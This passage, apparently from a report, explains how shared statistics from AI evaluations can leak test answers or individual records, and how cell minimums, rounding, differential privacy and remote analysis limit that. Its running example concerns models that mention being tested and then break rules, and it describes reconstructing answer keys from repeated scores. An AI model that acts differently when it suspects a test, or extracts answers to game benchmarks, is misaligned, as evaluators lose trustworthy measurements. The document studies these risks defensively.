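In practice, the number of digits in the score limits the attack. Each extra question doubles the number of possible answer lists, and a score with d digits can distinguish at most 10ᵈ of them, so it can reveal about 3.3 answers per digit, or at most 49 answers from 15 digits. Submitters can get around this limit by making several submissions. In each one, they can predict 50% for most of the questions, which adds the same amount to the log-loss whether the answer is yes or no, and recover the answers to the few that remain.

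Adding noise to the score doesn't necessarily protect the answers. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the submitter knows the largest possible error, τ. The submitter can then recover the answers if every pair of possible answer lists gives scores at least 2τ apart. The closest scores in the table differ by 0.39, so errors of up to 0.19 would not prevent recovery. If the noise is larger, the submitter can choose more extreme probabilities to spread the scores further apart, because log-loss has no upper limit.

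The 2021 team tested this on a list of 2,201 Titanic passengers, with survival as the secret label, using another loss function with no upper limit. On an ordinary computer, they recovered every label with 220 submissions when the noise was at most 0.0001, and with 1,100 when it was as large as the scores. They also showed that accepting only whole models, and not lists of predictions, doesn't prevent the attack, because anyone can alter the last layers of a neural network so that it ignores its input and outputs the chosen probabilities.

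Accuracy is a safer score to return because it has only n + 1 possible values for n questions. But a submitter who changes one answer at a time can still work out the result for every question by subtracting successive scores, so the evaluator also has to limit the number of submissions. The risk is greatest for multiple-choice tests, where the scores can expose the answer key. If the model writes free text, the score shows whether that text was right, but a wrong answer does little to narrow down the correct one.

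### The genomics precedent

Medical researchers have had to decide whether to publish summaries that might expose individuals. To find genes involved in a disease, they compare how common each of several hundred thousand DNA variants is among patients and healthy people. Until 2008, the US National Institutes of Health published these frequencies openly and restricted access only to individual genomes.

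Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to detect whether a known person's DNA is part of a group. For each variant j, their method compares the person's own value Yⱼ (0, 0.5 or 1, because people carry two copies) with the frequency Mⱼ in the group and the frequency Popⱼ in a reference population of similar ancestry:

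Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Popⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|

Dⱼ is positive when the person is closer to the group than to the reference population. The method averages Dⱼ over all the variants and divides the average by its standard error.

A single genetic variant reveals almost nothing about whether a person is in a group. Suppose half of all copies in the population carry the variant, and both of the person's copies do. In a group of 1,000 people, including this person raises the variant's expected frequency by only 0.0005, while chance typically moves it by about 0.011. Over 50,000 independent variants of this kind, however, the shifts add up to 25 and the chance variation to only about 2.5, which puts the total 10 standard errors from zero.

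In simulations, Homer and colleagues found that 10,000 to 50,000 variants were enough to detect someone who contributed between 0.1% and 10% of the DNA. In physical mixtures of DNA from more than 40 people, they identified everyone with no false matches. In mixtures from two people, the parents or children of a contributor also appeared to match. Their work was mainly about forensics, but they concluded that published frequencies don't hide who took part in a study.

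NIH removed the frequencies from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared, and required researchers to apply for access. In a background fact sheet, NIH (2008) reported that the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium and the Broad Institute had also withdrawn such data. NIH knew of no misuse, and it noted that an attacker would need to have at least 10,000 of the person's variants from another source. The attacker would learn only which group the person belonged to, but that could reveal whether the person had a disease. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) justified the removal as a precaution, because genetic technology was spreading and the statistical methods were improving.

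Ten years later, NIH reversed the rule for most studies. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, explained that the agency still knew of no case of anyone matching a person to a study this way, outside research showing it was possible. Scientists had meanwhile continued to publish summary results in papers and other databases. Institutions can still keep a study's summaries under controlled access if, for example, the participants come from an isolated population or have a stigmatised condition, according to NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019). In a draft policy, NIH (2025) again gave genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need access controls.

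The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because someone could run the calculation privately and never report it. A better argument for relaxing the rule is that the attacker must already have the person's genome, which usually reveals more than their membership in a study does. That argument fails when membership is the secret, but the exception covers such studies.

### What a correlation matrix reveals about an evaluation

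The risk of exposing individual records depends on how many summaries the owner releases, how precise they are, what the recipient already knows, and whether the recipient controls the inputs. The 12 numbers proposed earlier for the running example are exact, but they are few for 1,000 runs, and a typical outsider doesn't know any of the rows and can't choose the columns. The numbers therefore reveal rates and correlations but almost nothing about a particular run.

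The test questions are also safe in such a release, because covariances of yes/no columns and difficulty ratings contain none of their text. The column headings reveal more, since an evaluator who publishes a covariance between "mentions being tested" and "breaks a rule" tells the developer what the evaluation measures. Some evaluators want to keep that secret.

Questions become vulnerable when the matrix describes their wording in detail. Researchers often convert a text into an embedding, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers that represent its meaning. *FPLIER* (2026) examines a comparable risk in gene-activity data, where a server receives only pooled matrices from several sites, and identifies the covariance-like matrix as the most dangerous. An attacker can extract the main directions in which the records vary, project a candidate record onto them, and measure how much of the record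 those directions leave out. A small remainder suggests the record was in the data.

This test can be exact when there are more columns than records. Suppose an owner publishes the full matrix of products for 1,000 questions with 4,000 numbers each. The matrix contains at most 1,000 directions, and each of those questions is an exact combination of them, while almost any other question is not. A developer could use this to check which public problems an evaluator had borrowed for its secret test. With three columns and 1,000 runs, the matrix normally contains every possible direction, so every candidate passes and the test can't show which records were included.

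Model outputs are at more risk when the recipient already holds part of the record. Suppose an outside evaluator runs the test and knows the item and outcome of each run, but only the developer can see which runs mention being tested. This closely resembles the situation Dinur and Nissim studied. If the evaluator knows the averages, it can use each exact covariance between the developer's column and one of its own to calculate the sum of its own column over the runs that mention being tested. Cohen and colleagues use this kind of correlation as their example of a natural question whose answer leaks information.

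A few such sums leave nearly all of the 1,000 runs undetermined, and it would generally take 1,000 suitably different ones to determine every run. An evaluator who can define columns freely needs far fewer. A column with a 1 for one run and a 0 for all the others reveals that run, and a column with the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on reveals many runs at once. The developer can prevent this by agreeing on a short list of meaningful columns before the test starts. Even a complete reconstruction would tell the evaluator only which runs mention a test, not the reasoning itself.

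The risk is most serious for users, if the developer built the test from their conversations. Suppose a table breaks results down by language, country and topic, and only one conversation in the data is in Icelandic and about medication. A colleague who knows whose conversation it is could learn from the table how the judge model classified it. Publishing such tables repeatedly increases the risk. Ted describes research showing that successive releases of badly protected demographic statistics could expose transgender people, because an attacker could reconstruct the individual records behind two releases and see whose recorded gender had changed.

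*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) argues that detecting membership in a dataset rarely exposes anything confidential. An attacker can infer a secret attribute with certainty only if the data cover the whole population and all the records that match the target share the same value for that attribute. If the data are only a sample, the target can plausibly claim that the matching record belongs to someone else. This protects people when a developer samples ordinary conversations at random. It doesn't help if the test includes only conversations that mention self-harm, because membership then reveals that the target's conversation mentioned it. A developer could give summaries of such a test only to approved researchers, as NIH does for sensitive studies.

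### Minimum group sizes and rounding

Many data owners refuse to publish any count below a minimum, such as 10. This stops the most obvious leaks, but an outsider can still subtract one total from another, because 500 and 499 are both far above any likely minimum. The owner could also require a minimum difference between any two published groups, but an outsider could still combine more than two totals, as with the four questions above. A minimum size also doesn't protect the members of a large group who all have the same value.

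Hiding a small count often requires hiding others too. Suppose only 4 of the 300 runs that mention a test had broken a rule. If the developer withholds the 4 but publishes the total and the 296 runs that kept the rules, anyone can find the 4 by subtraction. In a two-by-two table with published totals, the developer would have to withhold all four inner counts, and then no one could calculate the correlation. This is a particular problem for safety research, where rare cases are often the interesting ones. In the study of evaluation awareness, only 4 of Olmo3-32B's 3,000 outputs scored 2 or more, so a minimum count of 10 would have suppressed that result.

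Rounding has to be fairly coarse to hide anything. A score of 82.4% means 412 correct answers out of 500 questions, or 411 out of 499, so percentages with one decimal place would still have revealed that the model answered the withdrawn question correctly. Whole percentages would have hidden this, because 82% could mean anything from 408 to 412 correct answers before the withdrawal and anything from 407 to 411 after it.

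Whether rounding hides a withdrawn answer can depend on luck. If an owner rounds counts to the nearest 10, a drop from 412 to 411 is invisible, but a drop from 415 to 414 appears as a drop from 420 to 410 and shows that the withdrawn answer was correct. Rounding to the nearest 10 also never changes a count by more than 5. Dinur and Nissim assumed this kind of limited error, and 5 is well below √1,000 ≈ 32, so an owner who published enough rounded totals for overlapping groups could still expose most of the column.

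Rounding makes the research less precise too. If the developer rounded the count of 20 runs that did both to the nearest 10, outsiders would know only that the true count was between 15 and 24. Even if they had the exact totals of 300 and 120, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.14 to −0.08. That range is about two standard errors wide, which is a lot of precision to lose in order to hide a count that reveals little about any run.

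For a few fixed tables about test runs, setting a minimum group size and dropping unneeded digits are still easy precautions. Neither guarantees that individual records stay private, because both rules apply to each number separately, while an outsider can combine it with later releases, other people's tables and private knowledge. For stronger protection, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021) recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise calibrated to limit how much any single record can affect the published results.

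## How much noise does differential privacy add, and does the correlation survive it?

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on a single record. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. To stay within the limit, an owner adds random noise to the numbers before publishing them. In the running example, the correlation remains clearly distinguishable from zero under a moderate level of protection, but not under a level ten times stricter.

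Takakura, Liew and Hasegawa (2025), in *Optimal Variance and Covariance Estimation under Differential Privacy in the Add-Remove Model*, give the standard definition. A procedure A, which turns a dataset into published numbers, is ε-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record. D and D′ can trade places, so the inequality limits the ratio in both directions. At ε = 0.1, one record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148.

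Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular run is in the data. After the outsider sees the published numbers, that estimate can rise to at most 52% if ε is 0.1, 73% if it is 1 and 99% if it is 5. Unlike minimum group sizes and rounding, differential privacy guarantees this limit whatever else the outsider knows. According to *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy* (Kao and Reiter, 2026), the values of ε recommended in the literature are around one or less, but data owners often use larger values to get more accurate results.

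### Adding noise to a count

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The owner first works out the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change it. For a count, this is 1. The owner then adds a random number z, drawn from a distribution with density

(1/2b) · exp(−|z|/b), where b = sensitivity/ε

In the running example, 20 runs both mention a test and break a rule. Without one of them, the count would be 19. The chance of publishing a number close to 25 is proportional to e^(−5ε) if the true count is 20 and e^(−6ε) if it is 19, so the ratio is e^ε, the permitted maximum. No published number gives a larger ratio, because any number's distances from 19 and 20 differ by at most 1.

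The noise has a standard deviation of √2·b. At ε = 1 the standard deviation is 1.4, and the published count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1 these figures are 14 and 30.

If a developer publishes more than one result from the same records, the values of ε add up. This rule is called composition, and it is why ε is known as a privacy budget. If the developer published the same count ten times, with fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, the total ε would be 10, and anyone could average the ten numbers to reduce the noise from 1.4 to about 0.45. The developer therefore has to set a total in advance and divide it among all the planned releases. The values of ε don't add up across separate sets of records, so if three models each have their own runs, each model's table can use the full budget.

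The budget allows more releases under a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a tiny probability δ to the right-hand side of the definition. Loosely, the limit set by ε may fail with probability δ. *Differentially Private Release of High-Dimensional Datasets using the Gaussian Copula* (Asghar, Ding and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula for this case. With a δ of one in a million, 100 releases at ε = 0.1 each use a total ε of about 6.3 instead of 10.

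Calculations that use only the noisy numbers don't weaken anyone's privacy protection. Outside researchers can therefore use a noisy table to compute a correlation, a regression coefficient or a ratio of rates as often as they like.

### Why the noise should not go on the correlation itself

Adding noise directly to the exact correlation requires a lot of noise, because the noise has to cover the worst possible dataset, and in some datasets a single record almost entirely determines the correlation. Suppose 999 runs have reasoning lengths between 100 and 101 words, and a cheating score that falls very slightly and linearly as length rises. Their correlation is −1, but adding one run with 10,000 words and a very high score can bring the correlation close to +1.

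*Better Private Linear Regression Through Better Private Feature Selection* (Dick, Gillenwater and Joseph, 2023) describes the sensitivity of the Pearson correlation as 2, the full width of its range. At ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of 2.8 however many runs were collected, while the correlation itself can only lie between −1 and 1.

The problem remains even with yes/no columns, which rule out such extreme values. Asghar and colleagues consider a dataset where one run has a yes in both columns and all the others have a no in both, which gives a correlation of about 1. Changing a second run's first column to a yes lowers the correlation to about 0.71. The sensitivity is therefore at least 0.29, and at ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of at least 0.41, about four times the correlation in the running example.

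The real data are much less fragile than this. One more run that mentions a test and breaks a rule would change the correlation of −0.107 by only about 0.005. But the developer can't simply scale the noise to this figure, because the amount of noise would then depend on the confidential records and could reveal something about them.

Adding noise to the four counts avoids the problem. Each run belongs to exactly one cell of the two-by-two table, so adding or removing a run changes only one count, by 1. The sensitivity of the whole table is therefore 1, and noise of scale 1/ε on each count is enough. The table below shows one possible draw of the noise, and the last column uses the same draw multiplied by ten.

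| | Exact | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test, breaks a rule | 20 | 21.3 | 33 |
| Mentions a test, keeps the rules | 280 | 279.6 | 276 |
| No mention, breaks a rule | 100 | 102.1 | 121 |
| No mention, keeps the rules | 600 | 599.2 | 592 |
| Correlation | −0.107 | −0.104 | −0.081 |

### Noise against sampling error

To find the typical error over many draws, multiply the standard deviation of the noise by how strongly each count affects the correlation, then combine the four results as a root of summed squares. For the proportions in the running example, this gives approximately

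added error ≈ 6.9/(ε·n)

Most of the added error comes from the smallest cell, the runs that show both behaviors. The next table compares the added error with the ordinary sampling error. The last column shows how many combined standard errors separate the correlation of −0.107 from zero.

| Runs | ε | Added error | Sampling error | Combined | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 3.3 |
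| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 8.9 |

With 1,000 runs and ε = 1, the developer loses almost nothing by adding noise, since the exact correlation was 3.4 standard errors from zero. At ε = 0.1, the noise dominates, and the count of 20 comes out negative about 7% of the time. With 100 runs, the noise makes little difference to the conclusion, because a correlation of this size would be hard to detect even without it.

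As the number of runs, n, grows, the error from the added noise shrinks faster than the sampling error. The noise on a count is the same size however many runs there are, and the correlation depends on counts divided by n, so the error from the noise falls as 1/(εn). Sampling error falls only as 1/√n. Four times as many runs cut the first to a quarter and the second to a half. The two are equal at about 48/ε² runs, which is roughly 50 runs for ε = 1 and 4,800 for ε = 0.1. Above that, the number of runs limits the precision of an outside researcher's answer more than the noise does.

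### What counts as one record?

So far, each record has been one run. The definition of differential privacy lets the data owner choose what counts as a record, and that choice determines what the guarantee hides and how much noise it requires. Suppose the 1,000 runs are five runs on each of 200 items, and the developer wrote the items from real conversations, using up to four from the same user.

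| One record is | What the guarantee hides | Runs per record | Added error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run | What happened in that run | 1 | 0.007 |
| An item with all its runs | Whether the test includes that item | 5 | 0.034 |
| A user | Whether the test includes that person's conversations | Up to 20 | 0.14 |

Removing a user with 20 runs can change the counts by 20 in total, so protecting users takes 20 times as much noise as protecting single runs. That is too much noise to detect a correlation of −0.107. A developer could instead count each run as a separate record and still advertise ε = 1, but a user with 20 runs would then have a guarantee of only ε = 20, which is almost no protection.

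If a test is made of invented tasks, protecting individual runs or items seems enough. If the items come from users' conversations, differential privacy should protect all of each user's items together. The developer may be able to reduce the noise by limiting how many items it takes from each user. This helps if a few users contributed far more than the rest. If everyone contributed four items, keeping only one from each wouldn't help, because the number of runs would fall by the same factor as the noise.

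The meaning of a quoted ε also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Takakura and colleagues count two datasets as neighbours if one has an extra record. Asghar and colleagues instead replace one record with another, which assumes that the total number of records is public. Replacing a run can lower one cell's count and raise another's, so they use noise of scale 2/ε. This would double the added error in the running example to 0.014. The replacement definition fits an outsider who already knows that a run is in the data and wants to learn only whether it broke a rule. Against that outsider, noise of scale 1/ε gives a weaker guarantee of 2ε.

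### Columns that are not yes/no

Takakura and colleagues extend the four counts to any columns with values between 0 and 1. Each run divides a single unit among four sums:

xy, x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and (1 − x)(1 − y)

Suppose x is a run's difficulty rating and y is whether it broke a rule. A run with difficulty 0.8 that breaks a rule adds 0.8 to the first sum, 0.2 to the third and nothing to the other two. Each run's contributions always add up to 1, so noise of scale 1/ε on each sum is again enough. Adding the right sums together gives noisy versions of n, Σx, Σy and Σxy, which can be used to estimate the covariance. For yes/no columns, the four sums are the four counts.

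The more obvious approach is to add noise directly to n, Σx, Σy and Σxy. One run can change each of the four by 1, so each needs noise of scale 4/ε. In the running example, this would raise the added error for the same privacy guarantee from 0.007 to 0.039, which is more than the sampling error.

Takakura and colleagues prove that their method's covariance estimate has a mean squared error of at most about 2/(ε²n²) for large n, and that no differentially private method has a better worst case when ε is small. They also tested the method on 10,000 simulated records with evenly spread values. Its mean squared error was less than about a tenth of that of two alternatives, so its typical error was less than about a third of theirs. Computing a correlation between such columns also requires their squares, which raises the number of sums from four to nine. The method also beat the alternatives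 by a large margin with nine sums.

To rescale a column to between 0 and 1, the owner has to set an upper limit for it. This is easy for a rating from 1 to 5 but hard for reasoning length. Suppose the owner sets the limit at 100,000 words, but both the average and the standard deviation are about 1,000. The rescaled values are around 0.01. If reasoning length and rule-breaking correlated at 0.3, their covariance would be about 0.001, and with 1,000 runs and ε = 1 the noise would be slightly larger than that. Setting a lower limit and cutting longer runs down to it would reduce the noise but distort the longest runs. Dick and colleagues point out that owners often struggle to choose limits without looking at the data, and that looking breaks the privacy guarantee.

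They avoid limits by using Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on order. For every pair of runs, it asks whether the run with the higher x has the lower y. With d such pairs among n runs, their version is

τ = n/2 − 2d/(n − 1)

The statistic ranges from −n/2 to n/2, and one record can change it by at most 3/2. When it is rescaled to the usual range of −1 to 1, the noise for 1,000 runs and ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.004. The statistic suits reasoning length or a fine-grained score. It is a poor choice for yes/no columns because most pairs of runs are tied, and this version breaks ties at random.

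### The cost of many columns

Three yes/no columns form three pairs. If the developer publishes a separate table for each pair and divides the privacy budget of ε = 1 equally among them, the added error triples to about 0.021, assuming every pair has the proportions of the running example. It is better to add noise once to the full table of eight counts. Each count for a pair is then the sum of two noisy counts, and the error rises only to 0.010.

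With ten columns, neither approach works for 1,000 runs. The added error would be about 0.31 with the 45 separate tables and about 0.11 with the full table of 1,024 counts. The developer would have to collect more runs, accept a larger ε or leave out some columns.

Choosing which statistics to measure can give more accurate results for the same privacy budget. Ferrando and Sheldon (*Private Regression via Data-Dependent Sufficient Statistic Perturbation*, 2024) reconstruct the sums for a linear regression from noisy tables of counts for pairs of columns. An algorithm called AIM chooses which tables to measure based on the privacy budget, then uses them to estimate the others. With up to 50,000 training records and values of ε from 0.05 to 2, this method predicted outcomes better than adding independent noise to the sums on three of four datasets, and about equally well on the fourth. It takes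 more computing time and needs columns with a limited number of values.

Analysts can also use some of the privacy budget to choose the columns. Dick and colleagues used their rank correlation to pick five predictors before running a private regression. At least one of two regression methods predicted better than a constant on 14 of 25 datasets, compared with 4 when they used every predictor. This approach suits an analyst who only wants good predictions, but it is riskier for studying causes because the selection might drop a confounder such as difficulty.

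For covariance matrices with hundreds or thousands of columns, such as those of text embeddings, differential privacy increases the number of records needed, whatever method is used. *On the Curse of Dimensionality in Private Sparse Covariance Estimation and PCA* (Kumar, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies the favourable case in which each column is related to only a few others. The number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of columns, d, without privacy, but at least with √d under differential privacy. Finding the first principal component under the strict version with δ = 0 takes a number proportional to d. Going from 100 columns to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies √d by 10 and d by 100. The paper also shows that PCA needs far fewer records if the first component itself involves only a few columns. That assumption looks wrong for the general first component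 of many evaluation scores, since nearly all the scores contribute to it.

### Confidence intervals that include the noise

Outsiders need to know ε and the type of noise, because the usual formulas for uncertainty allow only for sampling. For a published rate, Kao and Reiter give the variance

p(1 − p)/n + 2/(n²ε²)

where the first term comes from sampling and the second from Laplace noise. For the 12% rule-breaking rate, sampling contributes a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. The noise contributes 0.14 points at ε = 1 and 1.4 points at ε = 0.1.

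If an outsider ignored the noise at ε = 0.1 and used the ordinary standard error of 0.031 for the correlation, the 95% confidence interval would contain the true value only about 60% of the time. Ignoring the noise can distort significance tests even more. *Differentially Private Chi-Squared Hypothesis Testing* (Gaboardi, Lim and colleagues, 2016) simulated data with 100 equally likely categories and added noise at ε = 0.1. An ordinary test wrongly rejected the hypothesis of equal likelihood in all 10,000 trials, even with 100,000 records per trial. The paper's corrected test made this mistake in about 5% of trials, as intended.

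Correcting for the noise makes a real relationship harder to detect, but the loss of statistical power can be modest. Gaboardi and colleagues also tested for a covariance of 0.01 between two yes/no columns at ε = 0.1. With Laplace noise, the corrected test needed fewer than 3,000 extra records to match the power of the ordinary test on exact counts. That many extra records are easy to collect for a developer that can run its model automatically, but harder for an evaluator with a week of access.

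The interval's width also depends heavily on the method. In *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals*, Du, Foot and colleagues (2020) estimated the average of normally distributed values from 2,782 records at ε = 0.1. Their best method gave an interval 2.43 times as wide as one without privacy, while the best earlier method gave one 37 times as wide.

Small samples remain difficult with any method. In Kao and Reiter's simulations with a true rate of 10% and ε = 0.1, the average 95% interval for 100 records was 44 percentage points wide, even with a Bayesian method they favour. For 1,000 records, it was 7 points wide. With 100 records, putting the variance above into the usual formula gave intervals that went below 0% or above 100% almost 90% of the time.

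Kao and Reiter also assume that the owner publishes the noisy number unchanged, even if it is negative. Changing a count of −3 to zero loses information and biases the results, because it removes the low errors and keeps the high ones. An owner who wants a table without negative counts can publish both versions without weakening the privacy guarantee.

### Facebook's data on shared links

Facebook has released data protected in this way to researchers, in partnership with the academic initiative Social Science One. Each row describes a web address and gives numbers such as how often people viewed, clicked or shared it. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), Facebook included an address if its number of public shares, plus Laplace noise of scale 5, was above 100. This noise hides whether one person's share pushed an address over the threshold.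 Facebook treated the web addresses as public knowledge and added no noise to them, though it removed patterns such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers from them.

Facebook added noise to the numbers for each address, whereas the developer in the running example adds it to four totals. Researchers can therefore combine the rows in ways that Facebook never planned, and they have done so to study which news people read. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) estimates the popularity of media outlets from 31 months of data on views, clicks and shares. According to the paper, the noise was low enough for these estimates to be reliable, and Facebook had documented the amount for each variable. Adding up many addresses makes the noise smaller relative to the total. For an outlet with 10,000 articles, the total is 10,000 times the figure for a typical article, but independent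 noise is only 100 times as large.

Comparing individual addresses is harder. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), which used the data to study political segregation and the quality of news, cites work by Evans and King showing that ignoring the noise can bias results unpredictably. With one noisy predictor, the regression coefficient shrinks, just as it does when a model's answers vary at random. For noise with variance σ², it shrinks by the factor

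Var(x) / (Var(x) + σ²)

Facebook published the noise variance, σ², so researchers can subtract it from the observed variance and undo the shrinkage. With several noisy predictors, the noise in each one also affects the others' coefficients and can push them in either direction.

Correcting for noise can't fix the other problems described in the 2024 study. The threshold of 100 shares leaves out less popular links and may favour viral posts. Without data on individuals, the study might also miss small groups that spread a lot of low-quality information. The results also depended on Facebook's numbers being right before it added the noise, and the data contained errors that came to light only after researchers had started using them. A correction reportedly followed.

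An AI developer could copy this design by publishing noisy counts for each item. But with only five runs per item, the developer would be adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to counts between 0 and 5, and each item would have two or more such counts. The design works better with hundreds of runs per item. With only five, adding noise to the overall table is better.

### What the noise does not hide

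Differential privacy protects individual records, but a company's most sensitive secret may be the overall result. At ε = 1, outsiders can still calculate the 12% rule-breaking rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The method is designed to keep such totals accurate.

Hiding the rate would take far more noise than hiding a single run. Suppose the company wants to keep outsiders from telling whether the model broke a rule in 12% of runs or 6%, a difference of 60 runs. Protecting that difference as strongly as ε = 1 protects a single run requires noise with a scale of 60 on each count. The added error in the correlation would then be about 0.41, which is too large for useful research.

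Outsiders can also still see general patterns and apply them to individual runs. In the earlier Model A example, none of the 100 runs that mention a test break a rule. With noise, the published count might be 1 or −2, but an outsider would still conclude that a run in which Model A mentions a test very probably broke no rule. Differential privacy permits this because the outsider would have reached the same conclusion if that run had not been in the data.

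The noise also leaves the column headings readable, so it can't keep an evaluator's methods secret. It adds little protection to the fixed 12 numbers proposed for the running example, because they already reveal almost nothing about any individual run. The exceptions are when the recipient knows most of the rows or the owner plans many more releases. Noise is most valuable when the records belong to users, provided the privacy guarantee covers all of a user's records together. A company that can't accept outsiders knowing how often its model breaks rules should not publish the table, even with noise.

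## How can outsiders ask questions that no published table foresaw?

In the running example, the model mentions being tested and breaks a rule in 20 of the 1,000 runs. An outsider might want to know which came first. If the model usually broke the rule and only later wondered whether it was in a test, those 20 runs are no evidence about how suspicion affects behaviour. None of the tables proposed so far shows the order, and the developer probably wouldn't have thought of the question in advance.

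An outsider can write the analysis, and the developer can run it on the confidential records and send back only the result. This is called remote or federated analysis, and medical researchers have used it for over a decade.

### A fixed menu of commands

*DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-established system in health research, open-source software that dates from 2009. Each hospital or research institute keeps its records on its own server. A researcher elsewhere sends a command, such as a request to fit a regression. Each server runs the command on its own records and returns summary numbers, which the researcher's computer combines.

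A logistic regression takes several rounds, as with the GLORE method. In each round, the servers return the slope and curvature of the likelihood at the current coefficients. In most cases the final result is mathematically identical to the result from the pooled records. *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space* found 37 papers on regression and survival analysis of this kind, with methods that consistently came close to the pooled results.

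The server accepts only DataSHIELD's own functions, not ordinary code. These functions either create something on the server, such as a new column, or return a summary, and none of them displays the rows. The regression functions also don't return predicted values and residuals, because adding the two gives the outcome in each record. Further rules limit the summaries. The table below lists the defaults from Avraam and colleagues, and its last column applies them to the running example.

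| Rule | Default | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest non-empty cell in a table of counts | 3 | The server would release a split of the 20 runs into 16 and 4, but not into 18 and 2 |
| Smallest group a researcher may create | 3 rows | The researcher could study the 20 runs separately |
| Most parameters in a regression | 0.33 × number of rows | 330 for all the runs, 6 for the 20 runs |
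| Most categories a researcher may list | 40, and at most 0.33 × number of rows | The researcher couldn't list the names of 200 items |
| Blurring of points in a scatter plot | Averages over at least 3 neighbours, or noise with at least 25% of the variance | No point shows the exact values for a run |

The number of parameters is limited because a regression with as many parameters as rows can fit every row exactly, and its coefficients then reveal the outcomes. The data owner sets all these limits, and the researcher can see but not change them. Avraam and colleagues note that many owners require at least 5 or 10 records per cell, while an owner with data on a rare disease may need to allow cells with a single record. Owners of data on rare misbehaviour would face the same choice. The cell minimum also doesn't apply to empty cells, so the table that exposed Model A's runs in the earlier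 example would still be allowed.

The menu goes beyond tables and ordinary regressions. Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD*, show how to study the time until an event, such as a death. The usual method, Cox regression, compares each person who has the event with everyone still at risk at that moment, so it needs information about individuals at different hospitals. Svennblad and colleagues instead divide the follow-up time into intervals and model the rate in each one:

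rate = number of events / total time that people spent at risk

The software does not divide the data this way if any interval would have fewer events than the owner's minimum. The same method could show whether an AI agent that mentions a test takes more steps before it breaks a rule. With 120 rule-breaking runs, ten intervals would average 12 events each, so all ten would meet a minimum of 10 only if the events were spread fairly evenly.

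### What the rules leave to trust

A series of permitted answers can still expose a single record, for example when two groups differ by one row. DataSHIELD's default setting blocks some functions that researchers have shown attackers could use, including ones that generate new columns of numbers. But it still allows functions that create subsets, which an attacker could use to compare two such groups. The data owner can block these too, though honest researchers would lose some everyday tools for preparing data.

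The server also keeps a permanent log of every command, which only the data owner can read. A multi-step attack usually leaves an odd sequence of commands there. Avraam and colleagues admit that a single-command attack would look like normal work, so the programmers have to fix any function that allows one as soon as they discover it.

Svennblad and colleagues say the system assumes researchers are "honest-but-curious", meaning they may be nosy but follow the procedure. Someone who didn't follow it could in theory recreate some individual data by running unusual calculations in a particular order. Health institutions therefore vet applicants, make them sign agreements and can punish misuse. Avraam and colleagues also recommend that a person check the results before publication. These safeguards seem adequate for epidemiologists, who have little to gain from learning a stranger's blood pressure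 and could lose their careers for misusing data. An AI developer would have to be more careful about whom it admits, since some applicants might have ties to its competitors.

### Mock data

Writing code is awkward when you can't see the data. Banerjee and Bishop (2022), in *dsSynthetic*, give the example of a researcher who splits patients into men and women. A mistake would be obvious from the rows, but the researcher can't see them, so they have to request the counts of men and women and compare them with the sizes of the two new groups.

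Their software therefore gives the researcher an invented dataset with the same columns. To create it, the server can fit a series of decision trees to the real records, each predicting one column from others, and draw new values from the predictions. Alternatively, it can release only averages, spreads and relationships between columns, and the researcher's own computer generates the rows from these. Summaries that DataSHIELD would release anyway add no new risk. Decision trees carry slightly more risk, because a branch with only one or two people could reproduce their real values. Banerjee and Bishop therefore disabled the options that allow this.

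The researcher tests the code on the invented rows, using a local imitation of the server, and then sends the finished code to the real server. The invented rows don't have to be accurate, because the final answer comes from the real records. For numerical columns in an AI evaluation, the artificial rows described earlier would work. Mock transcripts are harder to generate automatically, but a developer could write five or ten by hand in the same format as the real ones.

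### Programs that the owner approves

A menu of statistical commands is little help to a researcher who wants to know whether the mention of a test came before or after the broken rule. The researcher needs a program that searches each transcript for both events and compares their positions. The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, open-source software for running such programs on other people's data. The researcher can submit any code, and the data owner reads it before deciding whether to run it.

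*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with the French video platform Dailymotion. The trial examined a correlation between whether a video was sexually suggestive and how much Dailymotion's algorithm recommended it. It was part of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against extremist content online that followed the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand.

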